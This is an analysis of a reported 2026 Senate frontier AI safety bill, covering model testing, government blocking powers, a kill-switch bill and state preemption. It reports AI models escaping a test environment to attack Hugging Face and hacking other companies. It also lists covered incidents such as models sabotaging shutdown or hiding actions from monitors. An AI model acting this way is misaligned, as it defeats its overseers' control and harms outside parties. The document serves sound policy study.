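The only reported detail in this example is that the commerce secretary could request proof of reasonable steps. Rozen did not report what evidence would count, so the company, tests and numbers below are invented.

A developer plans to release a frontier model, and the secretary asks for proof that the developer has taken reasonable steps to keep the model from helping someone produce a dangerous virus. The developer first submits a trial in which 40 volunteers with no laboratory training each plan a procedure using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Eight of the 20 people with the model produce a workable plan, compared with five of the other 20.

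The company correctly reports that the trial found no statistically significant difference, but the trial was too small for that to be very reassuring. The success rate was 15 percentage points higher with the model, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 14 points lower to 44 points higher, so the model could be useless or a great help. If a trial with 400 people found the same success rates, the interval would be about 6 to 24 points higher, which would be good evidence that the model helps.

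An official would also need to know which version of the model the volunteers used. If that version normally refuses dangerous requests, the trial's results reflect its refusals as well as its knowledge. Testing the most dangerous things the model can do requires a version without refusals and people skilled at using it.

The company next says that it has trained the model to refuse, added a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and set up a check for suspicious accounts. Its testers made 300 attempts to get past these safeguards, and all failed. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the share of attempts that would succeed at about three divided by the number of attempts tested, or 1 percent. If malicious users made 10,000 attempts in a year, up to 100 could still succeed.

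Even that calculation assumes the testers were as skilled and persistent as real attackers, who can share a method once they find one that works. The official could ask who the testers were, how long they had, and how quickly the company would notice and close a gap. The evidence would be much weaker if the company planned to let users download the model, because they could remove the refusals and run it without the filter.

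Finally, the company submits a favourable report from outside biologists. The report's value depends on who chose and paid them, whether they could test the model without its safeguards, and whether the company could edit their conclusions. Reviewers who spent two days with a finished product can confirm that the filter works on ordinary attempts, but they can learn little about the model's underlying abilities. ARI and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits in their coalition letter. The secretary could also check the company's claims by using the reported power to send government auditors.

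The official then has to decide whether the benefits of a further precaution would outweigh its drawbacks. The strongest request would be for the larger trial, because the first one didn't answer the main question. If the trial would delay the release by two months, the company could argue that its safeguards make the delay unnecessary. The official could reply that the safeguards matter so much only because nobody knows how dangerous the model is without them. A reasonable official might accept a limited release to known customers while the trial went ahead.

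The outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. In a negligence lawsuit, the injured person normally loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If a law made the developer prove its case, the developer would lose instead, and the company in the example might fail. If a law only required the developer to hand over evidence, the government would have to show that the developer's steps were unreasonable. Rozen's phrase "request proof" fits either reading. Failure could lead the government to block the model, so who has the burden of proof could matter as much as the definition of "reasonable".

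### Flexible or vague

The case for a general duty is that Congress cannot write detailed safety rules quickly enough. S. 3312 took more than eight months from introduction to a committee vote, and a list of required tests could go out of date in that time. A duty to take reasonable steps applies to new dangers without an amendment, and it becomes more demanding as better safeguards appear. It also lets developers choose the cheapest effective method, which they often know better than officials do.

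The objection to a duty of care is that a company cannot tell in advance whether it has done enough. Fox Rothschild called Blackburn's chatbot duty "vague", though it said the FTC's rules on minimum safeguards would mitigate this. An unclear duty also gives officials a lot of discretion. One secretary could accept a short summary of a company's tests, and the next could reject a thorough report from a company the president disliked.

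American courts have disagreed about how vague a legal duty can be. The FTC sued the hotel company Wyndham over data security after hackers broke into its systems three times, and Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what the law required. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. These cases suggest that a general duty can survive in court, but that officials who enforce it may have to tell companies precisely what to do.

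Supporters can also reply that "reasonable" has worked for more than a century in negligence law, but that argument is weaker for frontier AI. The word is fairly clear for drivers and doctors because courts have decided thousands of cases about them. Only a few companies build frontier models, and catastrophes are rare, so there would be few decisions to learn from. If the secretary's decisions relied on confidential evidence about weapons, the public might not see even those.

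Minimum safeguards would help most with this problem. A law could keep the general duty while the Commerce Department set specific requirements for known dangers, such as a minimum size for trials of biological risk. Companies would know where to start and would still have to respond to new risks. But they might treat the minimum as all they had to do, especially if the law protected any company that met it. The September coalition letter called for the government to set the standards, and a duty of care alone would leave companies to make the first judgement about their own safety.

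## Deciding who tests the models

A developer's claim to have taken reasonable steps is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Klobuchar told Reuters that the bill had to require developers to "work with government experts" on testing. Her wording could mean that the experts run the tests themselves, watch the company run them, or check the results afterwards.

### Where the negotiators stood on testing

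There is little evidence for Stan's claim on September 14 that "the fight is over who runs the safety tests." Stan took the terms of the draft from Rozen's reporting for Reuters, and neither of Rozen's articles describes testing as the main dispute. Gold reported a disagreement over how far the bill should go, which could include testing but also the power to block models. Cantwell did publicly differ from Klobuchar by asking for tests by "scientists and experts at our national laboratories", as Rozen reported, but she was not one of the negotiators.

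Thune spoke publicly about guardrails but did not say who should run tests. Cruz said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, according to Roll Call. He may have meant outside evaluators, which would put him close to Cantwell, or the federal courts, which would hear a company's challenge if the government blocked its model. In 2024 he resisted the bill on CAISI's predecessor (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026), which suggests some reluctance about a government tester.

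The anonymous accounts suggest that both companies and the government would test models. Rozen's sources said the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test products. KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) adds that developers would have to assess and report serious risks, and that the government might intervene if developers did not address those risks adequately. KFGO is a local radio station, and its report names no source for these terms. If both accounts are right, companies would test first and the government would test when it had a reason to. That would be a weaker rule than having the government test every frontier model before release.

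### Federal testing before the talks

The government already tested some frontier models, but only with their developers' consent. CAISI's predecessor signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, including some of unreleased models.

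Developers frequently provided CAISI with versions of their models that had reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part.

NIST's announcement gives no figures for CAISI's staff or budget. For the 2024 budget year, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on CAISI's predecessor institute. If each employee cost $250,000 in total, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, written before the institute became CAISI, urged Congress to give it permanent authority, adequate funding and well-paid technical staff.

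The White House was developing a separate procedure. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested safety reviews like those of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that other officials had to walk back his suggestion.

In the first week of June, Trump signed an executive order with a much milder request. He asked leading developers to voluntarily submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before public release, and gave federal agencies up to 30 days for the tests (Insurance Journal, 2026). The administration then negotiated with companies over voluntary release standards (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). By early August, it had finalised a framework for testing models'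 hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

The White House shared an outline of the framework with a handful of technology companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to publish them, in a letter led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act, according to LaCasse.

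Keeping some of this secret makes sense, because a developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to pass them. But that doesn't justify withholding which models the framework covers or what happens after a bad result. Without those details, outsiders could not judge how much the Senate draft would add to the existing procedure.

The tests in the June order were about hacking, so a model could pass them without anyone checking whether it could help make a biological weapon. They also came just before public release, too late to prevent an incident like the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which began during internal testing. In their coalition letter, ARI and other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

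The administration moved towards private auditors at the end of September, just as the Senate talks stalled. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that included independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reported on December 6, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

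These promises make it harder for the companies to argue that outside audits are unworkable. They also help opponents of a bill argue that Congress does not need to act.

### What each kind of tester would need

Testers can have several levels of access to a model. With ordinary access, they can only send it requests, as a customer would. A version without safeguards lets them measure its full abilities. If they can also retrain it, they can learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Records of the model's reasoning and actions help them notice if it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

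News reports on the draft do not describe a testing procedure. The table and the steps after it set out what four possible designs would require.

| Who tests | Access needed | Staff and security | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Full access, which it already has | Its own specialists, and a small government office to read the reports | The company |
| CAISI | Versions with and without safeguards, before release | AI specialists, and cleared staff and secure computers for weapons tests | Taxpayers, unless Congress charges fees |
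| The Energy Department | The same, plus the model itself for some tests | Weapons scientists, large computers, strong protection against theft | Taxpayers, unless Congress charges fees |
| Independent auditors | The same as CAISI, under a contract or a legal right | Private specialists, some with security clearances | The company, directly or through a shared fund |

### Testing by the company

The developer would notify the Commerce Department that it planned to release a covered model. It would run its own tests and file a report, and officials would read the report and ask questions. This is the quickest design, because the company's specialists know the model and no copy of it has to leave the company.

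The weakness of self-testing is that the company chooses the tests, how hard to try and when to stop. Its report can mislead even if nobody lies, because staff who are close to a deadline will look hard for a flaw in a test with a worrying result and have less reason to question a reassuring one.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about letting companies help certify their own products. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, which spared the agency from hiring enough engineers to do it. Two of the planes then crashed, killing 346 people. A House investigation concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency about the flight-control software involved.

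### Testing by CAISI

Under this design, the developer would give notice some weeks before release and supply the versions CAISI asked for. CAISI would run its tests, send the findings to the developer and the commerce secretary, and test again after any fixes.

If six developers each submitted four models a year and every review took 30 days, CAISI would have an average of two reviews under way at a time, which looks manageable. The workload would be heavier when companies release models within weeks of each other, as they often do to keep up with competitors, or if a law also counted large updates as new models.

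Congress would therefore have to decide whether a company could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time to review its model. Letting the company go ahead would make the review a formality whenever CAISI was short of staff, while making it wait would mean that the same shortage delayed models nobody had found to be dangerous.

CAISI also depends on the companies it tests. Its testing agreements are voluntary, so a company that dislikes a harsh evaluation can stop cooperating. The Commerce Department has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. A legal right of access would make it harder for companies to withdraw from testing, but it would not remove that incentive.

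### Testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed this design in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* describes. The programme would test advanced systems and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. In mid-September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on the bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

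Under the bill the senators introduced in 2025, developers would have to take part in testing and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system, but a bad test result alone would not trigger a ban.

If the bill became law, the energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the programme's results, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Hawley presented the programme as a modest step, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

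The department's main advantage is its national laboratories, which run some of the world's most powerful computers and design American nuclear weapons. Their scientists can tell whether a model's advice on a weapon would work, which a private auditor usually cannot do because the information needed to check it is classified. The laboratories have no similar advantage in judging whether an AI agent will deceive its operators.

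If this design fails, the most likely reason is secrecy. If the results are classified, outside experts cannot tell whether the tests were good or whether officials ignored a bad result. Trahan, whose House bill gives the work to the Commerce Department, said she wanted it "out in the open" and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Moving the tests to the Energy Department would also complicate the Senate talks, since a different committee oversees that department and could demand a say.

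### Testing by independent auditors

Cantwell's framework of October 7 combines federal standards with private audits. NIST would write and regularly update measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Government and outside experts would also test models continually.

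The framework is a set of principles, not a bill. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that the penalties were still to be worked out and might be civil or criminal.

The aide also suggested choosing testers according to the danger being tested. Tests of whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security experts, while outside groups might be better placed to test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This division makes Cantwell's October framework compatible with her September call for tests at the national laboratories.

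An auditor may be too lenient with the company that hires it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims have a similar weakness, because they rest on tests run by the companies or by vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and fund their work.

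If such a body also assigned the auditors, a developer could not choose a lenient one. But there are few developers to audit, and an auditor might still hope to work for one of them later. Qualified auditors may also be scarce at first. California's planned register of AI auditors is not due until 2029.

An audit just before release can also miss decisions that a company made months earlier. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, would instead station examiners inside the companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear power plants. They could see how a company uses a model internally, which would close the gap that the July intrusion exposed. But examiners who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions.

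### Government expertise and company self-grading

The best argument for industry self-regulation is that companies have most of the expertise, since they employ the people who build frontier models and can pay far more than a federal agency. In response, the November proposal cites the government's existing management of nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. That comparison is only partly convincing, because the government built the first nuclear weapons itself and has employed the relevant experts ever since, whereas it did not build today's frontier models.

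CAISI's record is better evidence. Its evaluations show that a government team can test unreleased models when developers cooperate, but not that it could test every frontier model on a deadline or deal with a company that was hiding something.

The case against letting companies test their own models holds even if the companies are competent. OpenAI had both expertise and full access in July, and its models still broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Government testers might also have failed to contain them. But the public first heard about the attack from Hugging Face, which is a good reason to require companies to report incidents and let outsiders check their reports.

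A law can respect both concerns by letting companies run most of the tests while the government chooses them, decides what counts as a pass and repeats some of them. Suppose a company reports 100 test results and five are false. An auditor who repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random, has a 68 percent chance of catching at least one false result. That may be enough to deter cheating, at a fifth of the cost of repeating every test.

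Spot checks cannot reveal a danger that none of the 100 tests was designed to find, so the government would still need enough experts to design new tests. It would also have to do the classified weapons tests itself. Rozen's sources described two powers, to request proof and to send auditors. These would suit this division of work as long as the auditors had a legal right to access the version of the model without safeguards.

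## Giving the government power to block a model

According to Rozen, the negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court, and the senators were still discussing how much power the government would have. A Senate aide and another person who knew about the talks told her about the blocking power, and an aide and a lobbyist described the role of the courts.

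### What the reports say about the power

Rozen's article is unclear about whether a judge or an official would first decide to block a model. She opened by writing that the bill would "involve federal courts if the U.S. government wants to block" a release, which could mean that officials would have to go to a judge first. She later wrote that companies could challenge the government's decision, which suggests that an official would decide first and a judge would only review that decision. The later passage is probably the better guide because it is more specific.

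Another description appeared in October in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*, a summary for traders of a Punchbowl News report. It says that Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power", but doesn't explain the phrase. An injunction is a court order, so a department normally has to ask a judge for one. "Ongoing" might mean that Commerce could ask at any time, including after release, or that an order would stay in force until a judge lifted it.

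The two reports probably refer to the same part of the draft, since both describe a government power, involving the courts, to stop a company. If Punchbowl's sources used "injunction" in its legal sense, the judge would act first, as with the injunctions in S. 3312. If they used the word loosely for any order to stop, they could have meant the official's decision that Rozen described. The negotiators may also have changed the provision in the six weeks between the reports, or the draft may have contained both a block before release and an injunction afterwards.

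### Choices in designing a blocking power

American safety law sometimes lets an official act first and sometimes requires a judge to decide first. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, and the mine's operator can contest the order later. In most other workplaces, the labor secretary has to ask a federal court to stop an imminent danger. Congress gave inspectors more power in mines, where a few hours' delay can kill everyone underground.

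Congress would also have to choose what evidence justifies a block. If a bad test result is enough, the government can act before anyone suffers harm, but the test may have measured an ability that the company's safeguards prevent customers from using. Requiring an incident would provide firmer evidence, but the government would have to wait for one to happen before it could act.

Blocking a model is less disruptive before release, because no customer depends on it yet. After release, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but businesses that have built products on it may have to shut those products down. If people can download the model, no order can recall the copies they already have, so the government would have to block it before release.

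An order could last for a fixed period, such as 30 days, or until the company fixes the problem. With a fixed period, officials have to justify the order again each time they renew it. A fixed period works better when the problem is a weak filter, which the company can replace, than when it is a dangerous ability that the model will always have.

The government's burden of proof is heavier when it has to ask a court for an order than when a court reviews an agency's decision. A court reviewing an agency's decision usually asks whether the agency considered the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion, so the agency can win even if the judge would have decided differently. When the government has to ask for an order, the judge weighs the evidence independently, and the government has to persuade the judge that it is right.

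### The blocking standard in Anthropic's bill

Anthropic had circulated its own bill in Congress. Politico published the text in October, so the bill's terms are much better documented than those of the Senate draft.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before it could stop a model's release or use. Stanciuc (2026) lists the conditions in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It must also threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The judge would sit in Washington, D.C., according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

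Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to make a detailed case to the court, separate from anything an independent evaluator had said. The judge would rule "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a model available. This is only partly right, because a judge would have to find an imminent risk of catastrophe, which is that harm, before granting an order. But the bill's instruction to the court does give a judge a reason to refuse an order even after finding such a risk.

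The word "imminent" may be a greater obstacle. A model that can teach people to make a virus is dangerous long before anyone starts making one. If a judge took "imminent" to mean that an attack was about to happen, Commerce would need evidence of a plot, which a test of the model cannot provide. A convincing test might be enough if the word meant that an attack could happen at any time after release.

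Anthropic had asked Congress in June for something broader, legal authority for the government to block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). The company listed four such risks, including AI that speeds up AI development, which is not among the bill's three grounds for a block. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, calling the bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". Cimino added that it left out some of what the company would eventually like in law.

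### An example: one model under two systems

The model, dates and costs in this example are invented. An outside evaluator finds that the model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The company replies that the evaluator tested a version without the safeguards that customers would encounter. It plans to release the model in ten days. The evaluator reports the finding after three days, based on the 72 hours that Anthropic's bill would allow for reporting an imminent risk.

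| Day | If an official can block the model | If the government must persuade a court first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator finds the problem | The evaluator finds the problem |
| 3 | The commerce secretary receives the report | The commerce secretary receives the report |
| 5 | The secretary forbids the release | Commerce lawyers start preparing a petition |
| 8 | The company sues | Commerce files its petition |
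| 10 | The model stays unreleased | The company releases the model |
| 22 | The court hears the case | The court hears the case |
| 40 | The court rules | The court rules |

The court takes the same time in both columns, but from day 10 to day 40 the model is off the market in one and in public use in the other.

Suppose the model would earn $4 million a day in profit. If it is safe, an official's block costs the company $120 million over the 30 days, and customers go without the model. Suppose instead that it is dangerous, and that each day of public use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does $100 billion in damage. The expected damage to the public is $10 million a day, or $300 million if the government has to wait 30 days for the court.

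Which system is cheaper depends on the probability, *p*, that the model is dangerous. The average cost of blocking first is (1 − *p*) × $120 million, and the average cost of waiting for the court is *p* × $300 million. Blocking first is therefore cheaper when *p* is above about 29 percent. A faster court would reduce both costs in the same proportion and leave this threshold unchanged. But if an attack would do $1 trillion in damage, the threshold falls to about 4 percent. Supporters and opponents of a strong blocking power may therefore agree about how courts work and disagree mainly about how bad an attack could be.

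The calculation assumes that the court decides correctly on day 40. If the evidence is still unclear then, a judge reviewing the secretary's decision would probably uphold it as reasonable, which could keep a safe model blocked. On the same evidence, a judge hearing the government's petition would probably deny it, which could leave a dangerous model on the market.

Anyone harmed by a mistaken decision to block or allow a model might receive no compensation. Federal court rules normally require a party that obtains a temporary injunction to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong, but they exempt the government. If a model that was allowed were used in an attack, the victims could sue but might not win.

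Temporary court orders would make the two systems more alike. A court could suspend the secretary's block on day 10 while it considered the company's lawsuit. Under the other system, a judge could order the company on day 9 to postpone the release until the hearing, if the law allowed it. The most important question could then be what each side must show in the first few days, before either has had time to repeat the tests.

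### Shutdown orders in the AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Lieu and Moran, would let the homeland security secretary act before a court does, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary could then order the company to cut off users or shut the model down, as long as the action was proportionate to the incident.

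One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. These thresholds are much lower than those in Anthropic's bill. Other covered incidents require no damage. The secretary could act if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from a monitoring system, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the last category could include a fairly minor mistake by an AI agent, although the proportionality requirement would rule out a shutdown in response.

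In the invented example, the secretary could not have acted on day 5, because the model had not yet done anything. If the company instead learns of a covered incident on day 20, it has 15 days to report it, so the secretary might not hear of it until day 35. If the secretary orders a shutdown that day, the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the shutdown continues in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

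A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. A company that earned more than that each year from its model could pay the fine out of revenue, but it would be crushing for one that earned $500 million. The secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

The bill covers an AI system if its training used more than $100 million worth of computing and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate system, a company's newest model would be exempt until at least the following January, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The secretary could correct this by rule, since the bill lets the department update the definitions within 90 days and then annually.

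Brad Carson, the president of ARI, supported the bill, saying companies should never deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The off-switch requirement would be useful whatever form the government's blocking power took, because a company cannot obey an order to stop a model if it has no technical way to do so.

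In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu as their caucus chair, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill during the lame-duck session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### What the government did without a new law in June 2026

The Trump administration had already stopped public access to a frontier model. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that the controls on Fable effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

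Export controls can lead a company to block a model for everyone because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company that offers a model online cannot easily check every user's nationality, so the safest way to comply may be to shut everyone out. The restriction was temporary, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

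On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Lieu and Obernolte, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking him to explain the department's legal authority for the action, technical evaluations and criteria. *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* (Shivaram, 2026) also described confusion about the administration's authority to suspend AI technology. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that by the end of June the administration was facing criticism for restricting OpenAI's models too. The lawmakers' letter was about Anthropic's models, so it is not evidence that the government used export controls against OpenAI.

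The main export control law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce restrict exports to protect national security. The department's defenders could argue that this power covers a model that would help foreign hackers. Critics could reply that Congress wrote the law to control what leaves the country, not to withdraw products from Americans. The act also exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary court review of agency actions. If Commerce relied on the act, the reported Senate draft would have given companies a better chance to challenge a block in court than they had in June.

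LawAI called the June action a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that it made federal legislation urgent. The group took no position on whether the restriction was wise, because that depended on how serious a vulnerability had prompted it. Its argument for a law holds either way, since a company needs to know in advance what would make the government stop its model.

### Objections to a blocking power

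The June restrictions also support the objection that a president could use a blocking power against a company he disliked. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. Even Hashim, who criticised Anthropic's bill, saw it as coming from a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch".

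Supporters of a blocking power can reply that the executive has already stopped a model without such a power. A law with fixed grounds, published reasons and a right to go to court could make abuse harder, but only if it also limited the older powers. Otherwise an official who lost in court could turn to export controls. Anthropic's bill is meant to prevent this by barring any other agency or official from suspending a model. As a result, according to Hashim, the bill arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

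Court review also would not stop a secretary from protecting a friendly company by declining to block its model. Under Anthropic's bill, only Commerce could petition the court, so if the department did nothing, no judge would see the evidence. If the secretary had to explain to Congress any decision not to act on an evaluator's warning, the refusal would at least be on record.

Companies also object to delay, because a developer can lose its lead over competitors even if it eventually wins in court. Lieu said of his own bill, "We don't slow down how they build their models", and compared it to crash testing for cars, according to his office. The comparison works fairly well for a bill that acts after release, since American carmakers certify their own cars before sale and the government can test them afterwards and order a recall. It works less well as a defence of the Senate draft, which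 would let the government block a model before release. The draft would better address the objection by setting a short deadline, after which the company could release the model unless the government had justified its order.

Some opponents fear that a block would help foreign developers, since an American order would not bind them. If a foreign company released a similar model for download a month later, the block would have delayed the danger by only a month and let a rival take the market. This is a good argument against blocking a model that is no more dangerous than those already available abroad. It is much weaker when the American model is well ahead, because a delay then gives governments and hospitals time to prepare. The argument also applies to the export controls the government already uses, which cut off foreign customers first and give them a reason to look for another supplier.

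The most serious gap is that a power to block releases would not cover models a company uses only internally, like the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. The Senate draft, as Rozen described it, would not have let the government stop that model. The AI Kill Switch Act would not have either, because it exempts incidents during testing and models a company does not offer to others, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The later incidents in which Anthropic and Meta models hacked other companies also happened during cybersecurity tests.

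Anthropic's bill is stronger on this point because it would let a court stop a model's use as well as its release. An "ongoing" injunction power in the Senate draft might have done the same. But officials cannot ask a judge to stop a model they don't know about, so either power would work only if companies also had to tell the government about their most capable unreleased models.

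## Deciding what happens to state AI laws

By September 2026 several states had passed laws on frontier models, and the negotiators had to decide whether those laws would still apply. Two Senate aides told Rozen that part of the draft would preempt state law, stopping states from enforcing their own laws on "certain risks posed by AI models".

Stan, summarizing the story for The Next Web, wrote that the draft "would also override state AI laws". That sounds much broader than what the aides described. States have passed laws on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring software, and a provision limited to dangers such as biological weapons would not affect any of them.

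This is one of the better-sourced parts of the draft. Rozen spoke to a lobbyist as well as an aide for her second article, so at least three people described the provision to her. None of the three senators mentioned it in the statements she quoted.

Her word "enforcing" suggests that the ban would cover existing state laws as well as future ones. The ban also seems to depend on the type of risk, so a longer list of catastrophic risks would take more power from the states. Rozen did not report the full list, whether the ban would expire, or whether people could still sue developers under state law.

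### Ceilings, floors and narrower limits

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can replace state rules on most matters of interstate commerce. If a bill doesn't mention state laws, courts must decide whether a particular state rule conflicts with it, for example because a company cannot obey both. Congress often includes an explicit clause to settle this in advance.

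If Congress sets a floor, states may add stricter rules, as many do by requiring more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. A ceiling bars states from going beyond the federal rule. Federal meat inspection law has a ceiling, and in 2012 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down California's extra rules on how slaughterhouses handle pigs that cannot walk.

Congress can also limit a ceiling to a set number of years, one stage of a model's life, or particular risks. The table applies each form to one requirement, the deadline for reporting safety incidents. New York's frontier law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state, while a House draft from June 2026 would give them 15 days to report it to the federal government.

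| Form of preemption | What happens to New York's 72-hour rule |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | It falls. The company has 15 days |
| Floor | It stays. The company reports to New York within 72 hours and to the federal government within 15 days |
| Three-year ceiling | It is dormant for three years, then returns unless Congress extends the ceiling |
| Bar on rules for model development only | It may fall for incidents in internal testing and stay for models in public use |
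| Bar on rules for listed risks only, as in the reported draft | It falls for incidents involving those risks and stays for the rest |

The July intrusion at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's internal testing and involved no weapon. If Congress barred states from regulating AI development, New York might lose its 72-hour reporting requirement for such incidents. The state would keep the requirement if the bar covered only biological and nuclear risks.

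A ceiling can also block lawsuits. Federal law bars states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that this bar stopped patients from suing under state law over devices that had passed the strictest federal review. Similar wording in an AI bill could end many negligence suits against frontier developers, unless Congress expressly preserved them.

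### The 2025 moratorium

Cruz had already tried to stop states from regulating AI, with a much broader proposal that contained no federal safety rules to replace theirs. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules keep out provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. Cruz therefore required states to observe the moratorium if they wanted additional federal broadband money, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

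The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, accepted this version. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed it. The governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to let states remain "laboratories of democracy", Insurance Journal reported.

Blackburn objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. Her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voice and image. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But states would have had to show that an exempt law put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Axios (2025). A company could have challenged a child safety law by arguing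 that it cost too much to obey.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than a day later. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, quotes her telling the Senate that it "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", whereas the states had passed laws. She and Cantwell then sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

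That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove his own proposal after the deal collapsed. The vote is also weak evidence of how senators would treat preemption paired with federal safety duties. But both sides learned from it that a broad ban could unite Democrats, Republican governors and child safety advocates against it.

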